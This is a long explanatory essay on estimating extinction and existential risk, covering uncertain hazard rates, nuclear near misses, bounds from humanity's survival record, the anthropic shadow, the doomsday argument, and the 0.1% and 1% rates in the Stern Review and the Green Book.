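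The difference arises because lowering a rate adds more years than raising it by the same amount takes away. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.5% lengthens the mean lifetime from 100 years to 200, but raising it to 1.5% shortens the lifetime only to 67. If the two new rates are equally likely, the mean rate is still 1% and the mean lifetime is 133 years. Whenever the rate h is uncertain, the average of 1/h is greater than 1 divided by the average of h, which is a case of Jensen's inequality.

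With Hellman's narrower range, the effect is smaller. Equal weights on yearly rates of 0.3%, 1% and 3% give a mean rate of 1.4%. The mean lifetime is 156 years, whereas the reciprocal of the mean rate is 70 years. The chance of surviving 50 years is 56%, compared with 49% at the mean rate.

The mean lifetime depends heavily on the lowest rate considered possible. In the first example, the 0.1% rate contributes 333 of the 370 years. If that rate were 0.01%, the mean lifetime would rise to 3,370 years, but the chance of surviving 50 years would rise only from 52% to 54%. If there is any chance that the hazard is zero forever, the mean lifetime is infinite.

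It can be infinite even if a zero hazard has no probability of its own. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post about why people value early rewards over late ones, describes a proposal by Sozou to give an unknown hazard an exponential distribution, in which low rates are likelier than high ones. If the mean rate is k, averaging the survival curves gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

With k at 1% a year, the median lifetime is 100 years. But the survival curve falls so slowly that the area under it, which is the mean lifetime, is infinite. The mean is finite only if very low rates are improbable enough to keep the average of 1/h finite.

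### Why the effective hazard falls

Imagine 3,000 worlds, 1,000 at each of the three rates. At first, the average hazard is 3.7% a year. After ten years, about 990 of the safest worlds, 905 of the middle group and 368 of the most dangerous are still intact, and the average hazard among the survivors is 2.1%. After 50 years, only seven of the most dangerous worlds are left and the average is 0.5%. Each world's hazard has stayed constant, but the average has fallen because the more dangerous worlds tend to be destroyed first.

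People who live in one world, without knowing which of the 3,000 it is, should lower their estimate in the same way as years pass without a catastrophe. The 3.7% figure is the right probability for the coming year and is misleading only when someone applies it to every year for decades.

These figures assume that the rate is unknown but fixed. If a new rate were drawn at random each year, we could learn nothing about the next year from a run of quiet ones, and the chance of surviving 50 years would be 17%, close to the result from using the mean rate. Real nuclear risk has an unknown underlying level and also varies over time. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

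### What 80 quiet years can show

Years without a catastrophe wouldn't change the forecast if the yearly rate were known and constant, but when the rate is unknown, they are evidence about it. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to learn from them. We multiply the weight on each possible rate by the probability of what happened at that rate, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

| Hazard rate | Weight before | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Weight after |
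|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 33.3% | 92% | 67% |
| 1% a year | 33.3% | 45% | 33% |
| 10% a year | 33.3% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The mean rate drops from 3.7% to 0.4%, and the mean lifetime rises from 370 years to about 700. Counting from 1955, as Hellman does, makes almost no difference.

Nearly all of the drop comes from eliminating the 10% rate. The record is only twice as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 1%, so it is weak evidence on the question on which most of the estimates disagree. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about large wars of any kind. In its simulations, which held the rate of war constant, most histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades after the Second World War. The same model produces a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War about once in 161 years.

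The calculation is valid only if the starting weights do not already reflect the quiet years. Hellman's bounds do, because he ruled out 10% on the ground that nobody had used the weapons for some 60 years. If someone took his range of 0.3% to 3% and updated it on 80 quiet years, the mean rate would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%, but most of that reduction would come from counting the same evidence twice. Barrett and colleagues run a similar risk when they check their model against 37 years without an inadvertent war, since they had already used the absence of launches to estimate how leaders would respond to an alarm. (There is also the observer selection effect: if a war would have left nobody to do the calculation, survivors will always find a quiet record.)

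### Are near misses data?

The years without war can't show whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%, so Hellman looks for further evidence in near misses. He compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always landed on tails, meaning no war. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge first, as in a near miss, then heads, meaning war, is more likely than the run of tails alone suggests.

His main example is Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Hellman argues that a risk assessment based on those incidents might have grounded the fleet before anyone died. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that the many close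 calls show at least that the chance of accidental nuclear war is not zero.

The analogy is weaker for estimating a rate. Engineers could count many tyre failures and test what happens when fuel leaks, but someone has to judge how close each nuclear crisis came to nuclear war. In one incident in 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer dissuaded him. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used, partly because one of the two officers wanted to fire. But two officers are a tiny sample, and the second officer's objection could equally be evidence that the safeguards work.

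False alarms can be read in the same two ways. Barrett and colleagues used US figures for 1977 to 1983, when there were about 1,000 low-level alerts. Six reached the next stage of review and none reached the president. Pessimists can point to how often the system gave a false warning, and optimists can point to how reliably people caught the mistake.

Near misses may also change the risk by teaching governments to be more careful. Hellman considered this in his Cuban calculation. Only the first of his three potential triggers led to a crisis, which suggests that governments learned from it, though not enough to prevent the other two triggers. He judged that these points roughly cancel out and kept the chance of a trigger leading to a crisis at one in three. In the 2024 survey, about 15% of participants said an accidental nuclear detonation would lower their estimate of the risk, because it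 might prompt governments to act. On the other hand, any list of near misses is probably incomplete. The story of the submarine's torpedo came out only in 2002, and the US military stopped publishing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s.

These objections make any rate based on near misses very uncertain, but they don't justify ignoring the incidents. A crisis with even a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war is important evidence, and leaving it out amounts to treating that chance as zero. Graves made much the same point to a critic who accused him of speculating, saying that people who refuse to estimate the danger end up acting as if it were negligible.

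Vinton Cerf, the internet pioneer who debated Hellman, accepts the near misses as evidence but sees no need to turn them into a rate. He thinks numbers confuse many people and can be twisted by others, and that the role of luck in past crises already shows the risk is unacceptable. Hellman replies that disagreements are hard to settle without numbers. His example is two former US defence secretaries who disagreed about deterrence. James Schlesinger expected to need it "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara thought it would eventually destroy nations. Hellman has also suggested estimating only how often major crises occur and working to make them rarer, which would avoid guessing the odds of a war that has never happened.

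## The natural extinction rate: what 200,000 years of survival can show

Eighty years without nuclear war is too short a record to show whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%. But humanity has survived natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease for about 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this longer record to set an upper limit on the yearly chance that nature alone wipes out humanity. The record reflects the risk from all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones that a total of the known risks would leave out.

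### From a survival record to a bound

The oldest fossils that clearly belong to anatomically modern humans come from Ethiopia and are about 195,000 years old. Fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though their skulls may be more primitive. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors used 200,000 years as their most cautious figure for how long humans have survived. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of surviving t years is then exp(−μt).

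To get a bound from this, they had to choose how improbable our survival must be under a given rate before they would reject that rate. If L is the chosen probability, the highest acceptable rate solves exp(−μt) = L, which gives

μ = ln(1/L) / t

If L is 10%, the bound is ln(10), or 2.30, divided by 200,000. That gives 0.0000115 a year, or 1 in 87,000. If L is one in a million, the logarithm rises to 13.8 and the bound to 1 in 14,000 a year. (They compared each rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, but the chance of surviving 200,000 years at that rate is 99.8%, so this barely changes the bounds.) For the same L, a record twice as long would halve the bound.

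| Start of the record | Length | Bound if L is 10% | Bound if L is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

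Even the loosest bound puts the natural extinction risk at 0.7% per century at most, and 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.1% per century.

The 10% is the chance of surviving 200,000 years if the yearly extinction rate is 1 in 87,000. A reader can easily mistake it for the chance that the rate is at least that high, given that we survived. Calculating that chance requires starting weights for the possible rates, as with Hellman's estimate. If all rates from zero upwards get equal weight, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1 in 87,000 is also 10%. If each tenfold range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 gets equal weight instead, the chance is only 0.6%.

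If the yearly risk of extinction has varied, the bound applies to its average over the whole record. If the risk had risen to 1 in 1,000 a year only in the last thousand years, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving those years, so we can't rule that out from the record.

### Checks against other species and known hazards

Extinction rates for mammals give an independent check. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. Among our closer relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If those medians are half-lives, they imply yearly rates of about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Some of these species probably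 died out because of our ancestors, so the natural rate may be lower.

Known catastrophes are also rare enough to fit the bounds, with one apparent exception. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. But volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur once every 17,000 years, by one estimate. That rate would exceed the 1-in-87,000 bound if all such eruptions caused human extinction, but the evidence suggests that they don't. Humans survived the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

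### The anthropic shadow

The obvious objection is the observer selection effect. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record, so anyone who studies it will find that their species has survived, however large the danger was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how large the bias might be. ("Anthropic" refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist.) Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, but people survive on only 50 of the planets that have one. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true probability is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see.

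This factor grows as events become deadlier, without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in the historical record as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. Histories containing such events lie in what they called the anthropic shadow. They thought the problem was worst for hazards known mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. But astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have prevented anyone here from observing it.

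### How Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for the bias

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that a species must take a further step, such as the origin of language, writing or science, before it can study its own past. Only lineages that take this step before dying out will include anyone who can calculate an extinction rate. The researchers then recalculated their bounds under four models of when the step happens.

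In the simplest model, the step happens by chance and is equally likely in any year. However slow the step is, allowing for it loosens the 1-in-87,000 bound to at most about 1 in 53,000, and the 1-in-14,000 bound to at most 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because, where extinction is common, the survivors are mostly those that took the step early. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and the step usually takes a million years. The few lineages that take the step before going extinct will have done so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists will find a record of about 1,000 years, far shorter than our 200,000-year record.

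The bias becomes severe only if the step needs a fixed amount of time. If science could not have arisen in the first 195,000 years, every scientist would find that humanity had survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence. The 10% criterion would then give a bound of about 1 in 2,200 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find this model implausible because it requires humanity to have been enormously lucky to survive, yet doesn't allow luck to affect when science developed. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts such an unlikely coincidence should allow some chance that science could have developed early. Archaeology also suggests that the timing could have been different. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa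 as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

### Thomas's reply: the bias cancels

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors will see if the true rate is 50%. But someone estimating a risk must do the reverse and work out the true rate from what survivors see, and planets with a high rate seldom have survivors.

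To extend the example, suppose life has lasted eleven periods of a million years each and the record shows one eruption. The true rate could equal the observed frequency, 1 in 11 per period, or it could be the 1 in 2 that the correction would suggest.

| | True rate 1 in 11 | True rate 1 in 2 | Which rate the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life lasts eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | The lower, by 281 to 1 |
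| Chance of one eruption in the record, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | The higher, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.054% | The lower, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. The effect is real, but survival itself is much stronger evidence in the other direction, and together they favour the observed frequency. The 72 to 1 ratio is the same one a coin-tosser would get from one head in eleven tosses. Thomas imagines that the coin-tosser has a dog that sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. If the owner has already counted the heads, the dog's silence adds no information about the coin. Likewise, once we know how many eruptions there were, the fact that we survived them adds no information about how often they happen.

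Thomas finds the same mistake in the models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used. The researchers took it as given that humans developed science before dying out, but this is itself evidence against a high extinction rate. The full evidence is that humanity has survived for t years and has developed science by now, which has probability F(t) × exp(−μt). Here μ is the yearly extinction rate and F(t) is the chance that a surviving species develops science within t years. Since F(t) does not depend on μ, it multiplies the likelihood of every extinction rate by the same amount. This leaves the original bounds unchanged, even if science needs a fixed 195,000 years.

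### Assumptions about who one is

To show that survivors have no special problem, Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars. Jill would have existed even if a volcano had sterilised the Earth, so her evidence has no survivorship bias. Once they have shared everything they know, the only difference is that one can say "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill". The anthropic shadow would matter only if that difference were evidence about volcanoes. Thomas considers being Jack and being Jill equally likely whatever the eruption rate, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

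A self-locating belief is a belief about which observer one is, rather than about what the world is like. Philosophers disagree about the rules for forming such beliefs. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two standard proposals. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also count their own existence as evidence for any hypothesis that makes it more likely.

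Under the self-indication assumption there is no shadow, because Jack's existence is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only the people alive on Earth in Jack's generation, Jack is certain to find that the Earth has survived, so its survival gives him no evidence about how rare fatal eruptions are, and there is a shadow. If the class also includes Jill, the Earth's survival does count as evidence.

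Thomas prefers not to depend on either assumption. He argues that, in ordinary circumstances, people who know the chance of an event should be exactly that confident in it, without first asking how the event would affect the number of observers. He accepts that this premise will be controversial. But the alternative is hard to accept, since people would have to consider even a coin toss's effects on future population before judging its odds.

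*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, also argued against the correction, though with extreme uncertainty. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks instead that the bias is real and probably shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. He worries that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. A catastrophe can be overdue only if the danger builds up over time, like strain in a fault, and not if the hazard is constant. If Thomas is right, survivorship gives us no reason to suspect that the Earth has been lucky so far.

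The dispute makes little practical difference to the bounds on natural extinction. Even the full correction loosens them by less than a factor of two, unless science needed an almost fixed time to develop.

### Using the date of Earth's formation

The bias would matter most for an event that destroys everything it reaches, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it coming or find traces of it elsewhere. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence about such events that does not rely on our own survival.

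For most planet-destroying events, they could point to other planets. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and we would still be here if one had. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, so they used the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier.

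Tegmark and Bostrom began with an astronomical model of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They multiplied the number for each date by exp(−t/τ), where t is the time since the Big Bang and τ is the average time between catastrophes at a given place. This gives the distribution of formation dates for planets with observers. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only 0.1% would. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

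They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve. A planet's region must survive until the planet forms and then while life evolves on it, and the probability of both is the product of two exponentials. The exponential for evolution is the same whenever the planet formed, so it cancels. The model of planet formation matters more, but they estimated that its assumptions could shift the results by only about 20%.

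Thomas thinks they discarded useful evidence. If our survival for 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang counts directly as evidence, then the 5% threshold gives a τ of at least 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion. On that view, their bound is valid but lower than it needs to be.

### Kent's objection to tiny probabilities

Tegmark and Bostrom also applied their result to particle accelerators, which some people had feared might set off a similar catastrophe. According to an earlier safety review, cosmic rays cause equivalent collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so the risk from an accelerator should be below one in a trillion a year.

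Two years earlier, Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, had asked how small such a number needs to be. He was responding to safety studies of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The main worry was that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into another form of matter. One group of physicists had put the risk over ten years of operation below 1 in 50 million and called this safe. Kent multiplied this bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. A second group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to up to 60,000 expected deaths.

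The first group had also declared it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the true risk were at the bound of 1 in 50 million per decade, the Earth's mean lifetime would be 500 million years, and the chance of destroying the planet within that time would be 63%.

These figures were upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero, since physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets don't exist. He objected that the bounds alone were not as reassuring as people claimed. The bounds were also less strict than they looked. The second group based its figures on the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, assuming a rate at which one disaster would be expected over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving at that rate. Using the 10% criterion behind the 1-in-87,000 bound would have more than doubled the group's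 figures.

Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. A catastrophe that kills everyone is about a billion times as deadly, so the same standard would require a yearly risk below 1 in 10^15. If future generations count, he estimated that the limit would be ten million times lower. Tegmark and Bostrom's yearly risk of one in a trillion equals only 0.008 expected deaths a year among today's 8 billion people, but it is a thousand times Kent's first limit.

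Kent's limits may be too strict because they leave out the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. He accepted that this criticism was partly fair. Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Under his multiplication, an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the tightest bound from our survival record, would amount to about 9,000 expected deaths a year.

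### The doomsday argument

A much more pessimistic estimate comes from counting births instead of years. About 100 billion people have been born so far. The doomsday argument treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, so it would be surprising to find ourselves among the first 1%. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, derived a simple formula from this idea. If r people have been born already, the chance that humanity ends before another B births is

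B / (B + r)

The median is therefore another 100 billion births, which would take about 700 years at the current 140 million a year. After allowing for uncertainty about past births, Simpson put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13%, which he described as roughly 0.2% a year. (Spread evenly over the 84 years from 2016, 13% is nearer 0.17%.)

The 0.2% yearly rate is a poor guide beyond this century. If it stayed constant, the half-life would be about 350 years, half of Simpson's median. In his formula, the hazard falls as more people are born, because each birth is evidence that more people will ever live. With steady births, the survival curve has the same shape as Sozou's curve for an unknown hazard, so the mean lifetime is infinite.

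Simpson's rate is also about 170 times the 1-in-87,000 bound. Both can be right because his rate covers every cause of extinction, including new ones, and because far fewer people were born each year for most of the past. But he calculated it without using any information about what might cause extinction.

The most common objection uses the self-indication assumption, under which the chance of existing at all is proportional to humanity's total population, N. This favours a large N. The chance of having any particular place in the birth order is 1/N, which favours a small one. The two effects cancel, so our place in the order shows only that N is at least as large as the number born so far. Simpson replies that a larger number of observers could just as well come from more civilisations as from bigger ones, so it is no evidence about the size of ours. His reply depends on his model of how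 civilisations vary in size. The self-indication assumption also leads to what Brewer and colleagues call the "Presumptuous Philosopher" problem, in which people strongly favour theories of a highly populated universe simply because such theories give them more chances to exist.

Another objection is that the result depends on the reference class. Someone who counted only people born since the invention of nuclear weapons, perhaps 10 billion, would get a median of about 70 years. Simpson answers that this starting point is unfair, because people can choose a recent landmark only after it has happened. Brewer and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of class does not affect the important conclusions if the class is large enough for the question.

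A more basic objection is that nobody has to reason as if they had been picked at random. According to *Against Self-Location* (2024), people may reason this way when no physical process has placed them at random, but they may equally choose not to. Thomas's rule about known chances leads to a similar result. If we knew the chance of extinction from studying its causes, our place in the birth order would give us no reason to revise our estimate.

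Some versions of the argument may escape these objections. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) considers one based on importance. If humanity has a long future, people living now would be among the most influential who ever exist, because the present seems to be a turning point in history. Being that influential seems very unlikely in advance, so perhaps humanity has no long future. Mogensen thinks this version avoids the original's crucial flaw, but that we can still resist its conclusion.

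### Why new risks escape the bound

The bounds from our survival record cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen since early humans faced them. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so for extinction by nuclear war, t is 81 instead of 200,000. With the same 10% criterion, the formula gives a bound of 2.8% a year, about 2,500 times as high as the bound for natural risks. There is no record for a technology that doesn't yet exist.

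Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the Cuban missile crisis to show how easily a new risk could exceed their bounds. Taking Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of war, one in three, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been 1 in 3,000 even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction. That is more than four times their loosest bound and more than 250 times their tightest.

Modern conditions can also make an old danger worse. A disease that would once have stayed in one region can now spread worldwide by air travel, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The survival record is still informative, because it implies that modern conditions would need to have raised the risk from natural disease by a factor of at least 14, or 870 under the tightest bound, for it to have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year.

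Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, is more sceptical. He thinks deep history is weak evidence about the present risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards, and that pandemics, asteroids and comets, and space weather could all be large risks. Part of his argument is that early humans had no power grids for a solar storm to destroy, and that their survival doesn't show how often a disaster might cause modern civilization to collapse without killing everyone.

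Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, made a separate estimate in 2020 that included new risks. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), he put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI responsible for about ten percentage points. A one-in-six chance over 80 years works out to 0.23% a year, or about 200 times the 1-in-87,000 bound on natural risks. His estimate depends on his judgement of technologies that humanity has had for decades at most.

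## The Stern Review's 0.1% a year: extinction risk in economic policy

Economists use extinction probabilities mostly to decide how much weight a government should give to people who will live long after its decisions. The best-known case is the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which Nicholas Stern and his team wrote for the British government in 2006. The review discounted the welfare of future people by 0.1% a year, solely because those people might never exist.

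### A discount rate that is a hazard rate

Governments usually count £1 next year as worth slightly less than £1 today. Many economists build the yearly discount rate, r, from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. δ discounts welfare itself, so that a good year of life in 2126 counts for less than an equally good one today. The Stern Review set g at about 1.3% a year, μ at 1 and δ at 0.1% a year, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%.

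Many other economists chose a higher δ because people are impatient. Stern thought a person's welfare should not count for less because they are born later, but he allowed for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. If humanity has a chance S(t) of still existing in year t, the expected welfare of that year is S(t) multiplied by what its welfare would be if humanity survives. Future welfare is therefore discounted at the hazard rate.

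A constant 0.1% a year compounds to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century and gives a mean lifetime of 1,000 years. If every year of human existence has the same value, the discount weights add up to the mean lifetime:

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … = 1/0.001 = 1,000 years

The sum of the weights measures how much of the future a government counts. When δ is 0.1%, the weights add up to 1,000 years, and only 9.5% of that total falls within the first century. When δ is 1.5%, they add up to 67 years, with 78% in the first century.

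### Where the 0.1% came from

The Stern Review worked out what various discount rates would mean if extinction were the only reason for discounting. It did not derive the 0.1% from data on asteroids, wars or anything else. It remarked that even 0.1% a year seemed high, because humanity could hardly have lasted this long at that rate. (The chance of surviving 200,000 years would be exp(−200), effectively zero.) A rate of 1.5% would mean a 78% chance of extinction within a century, which the review considered implausible. The 0.1% was thus a generous allowance for extinction in an argument against higher rates.

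Readers later mistook the Stern Review's 0.1% figure for a finding. In 2016 *The Atlantic* used it to report that an average American was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The magazine then added a correction saying it had presented a modelling assumption as a vetted scholarly estimate.

Most of the economists who attacked the Review, including William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, objected that Stern had left out ordinary impatience, which shows up in market interest rates. They did not dispute the odds of extinction. Including impatience would raise δ, and in one reconstruction of the Review's base case, raising δ from 0.1% to 1% cut the average damage from climate change from 4.0% of consumption to 1.3%.

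Another objection is that Stern treated an unknown rate as known and permanent. At exactly 0.1% a year, humanity has a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, which is about as long as people have farmed. Giving just 10% weight to a rate of 0.001% a year raises that chance to about 9%. Averaging over Hellman's possible rates lengthens the expected lifetime for the same reason.

Using a fixed rate also leaves out the main benefit of a policy that makes extinction less likely, because such a policy changes the survival curve. A fixed rate is still reasonable for discounting the benefits of a flood barrier, which has no effect on whether humanity survives.

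### The Green Book's 1%

British officials must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* when they propose significant public spending. For years its discount rate has included a component called catastrophic risk, or L, which is ten times Stern's figure. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force from February, the formula was

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

L covered much more than the risk of human extinction. HM Treasury described it as an allowance for unpredictable risks that officials do not normally include in an appraisal, such as disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. It also included a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. If L were the yearly chance of human extinction alone, humanity's mean lifetime would be 100 years and the chance of extinction within a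 century would be 63%.

Other parts of the guidance confirm that L was not an extinction rate. HM Treasury told officials planning overseas aid that catastrophic risk can differ significantly between countries, which could not be true of human extinction. For very long projects, it included a second set of rates that left out pure time preference, in response to Stern's ethical argument. The total rate in that set is 0.86% after 300 years, which is below the initial 1% for L alone. Still, HM Treasury invited confusion by calling the 1% a value for "the probability of catastrophic risk".

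An independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, found that L mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommended keeping the 1% but giving it a single meaning, a premium for the risk that a project's benefits shrink when the whole economy does badly. Their new formula handles disasters separately:

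risk-free rate = 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

The last 0.5% is subtracted from the discount rate to account for rare disasters. A disaster that leaves survivors much poorer makes each extra pound more valuable to them, which is a reason to set more aside now. Extinction risk raises the rate instead, because nobody would be left to benefit.

After comparing this result with bond yields, a survey and practice in other countries, Freeman and Groom rounded it to 2%, and the 1% premium brought the total to 3%. They proposed 1.5% for projects that pay off mainly in a severe crisis, such as pandemic preparedness. At that rate, a benefit of £100 in 30 years would be worth £64 today, compared with £41 at 3%.

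The Treasury cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% on 28 October 2026, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026). Readers can't tell from the new rate which meaning of L applies, because the reviewers kept L at 1% and cut the rest of the formula from 2.5% to 2%. Under either meaning, citing the Green Book as an official estimate that humanity has a 1% yearly chance of dying out would be a mistake.

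### A mean made of unforecast centuries

Stern's mean lifetime of 1,000 years assumes that the yearly rate never changes. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, shows how much the mean depends on that assumption. His estimate applies only to about the next hundred years, and it covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a permanent collapse that leaves some people alive.

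If the same one-in-six risk returned every century, the mean wait would be 600 years. If humanity instead faced that risk once, and the risk then dropped to 0.01% a century, the mean wait after the first century would be a million years. Humanity would have a five-in-six chance of surviving the first century, so the overall mean would be about 833,000 years. That is nearly 1,400 times the first mean, although the forecast for the coming century is the same in both cases.

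The next table varies how long the dangerous period lasts before the risk drops to 0.01% a century.

| Length of the one-in-six period | Chance of getting through it | Mean time to an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 83% | 833,000 years |
| 5 centuries | 40% | 402,000 years |
| 10 centuries | 16% | 162,000 years |
| 20 centuries | 2.6% | 27,000 years |
| 50 centuries | 0.01% | 710 years |
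| For ever | 0% | 600 years |

Nobody has forecast the risk in the year 3000, let alone for the million years after that.

### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Whether it is true greatly affects the value of reducing risk today, so it matters to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority.

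David Thorstad worked out the contrast with a simple model. If every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous, eliminating this century's risk adds one century to the expected future. With a risk of one in six per century, the mean rises from 600 years to 700. The gain is still one century if the risk is one in two or one in a thousand, because a greater danger leaves a shorter future to save. Under the one-century version of the time of perils, eliminating this century's risk adds about 167,000 years. Even lowering it from 16.67% to 16.5% would add about 1,700 years, compared with one year if later centuries stay as dangerous.

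So people who think the present is very dangerous can't conclude from this alone that reducing the danger has astronomical value. They also have to assume that the risk will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low. Thorstad examined the usual reasons for expecting this and found them too weak. Settlements on other planets would take a long time to become self-sufficient and would not protect people from every danger. Humanity may grow wiser, but there is little evidence that it will do so fast enough to cut the risk a thousandfold within a few generations.

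Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a permanently high risk would also be strange. The survival record suggests that existential risk was very low for most of human history. The most surprising claim is that it has jumped to one in six, and anyone who accepts that should find a later fall only a little more surprising. Few dangers in ordinary life stay at one in six for many periods in a row. For example, a person with a serious infection usually either dies or recovers.

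That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because an infection is a single event, while new technologies may keep arriving. The risk could also rise and fall repeatedly, or it could drop only to 1% a century, which would give a mean lifetime of about 8,400 years.

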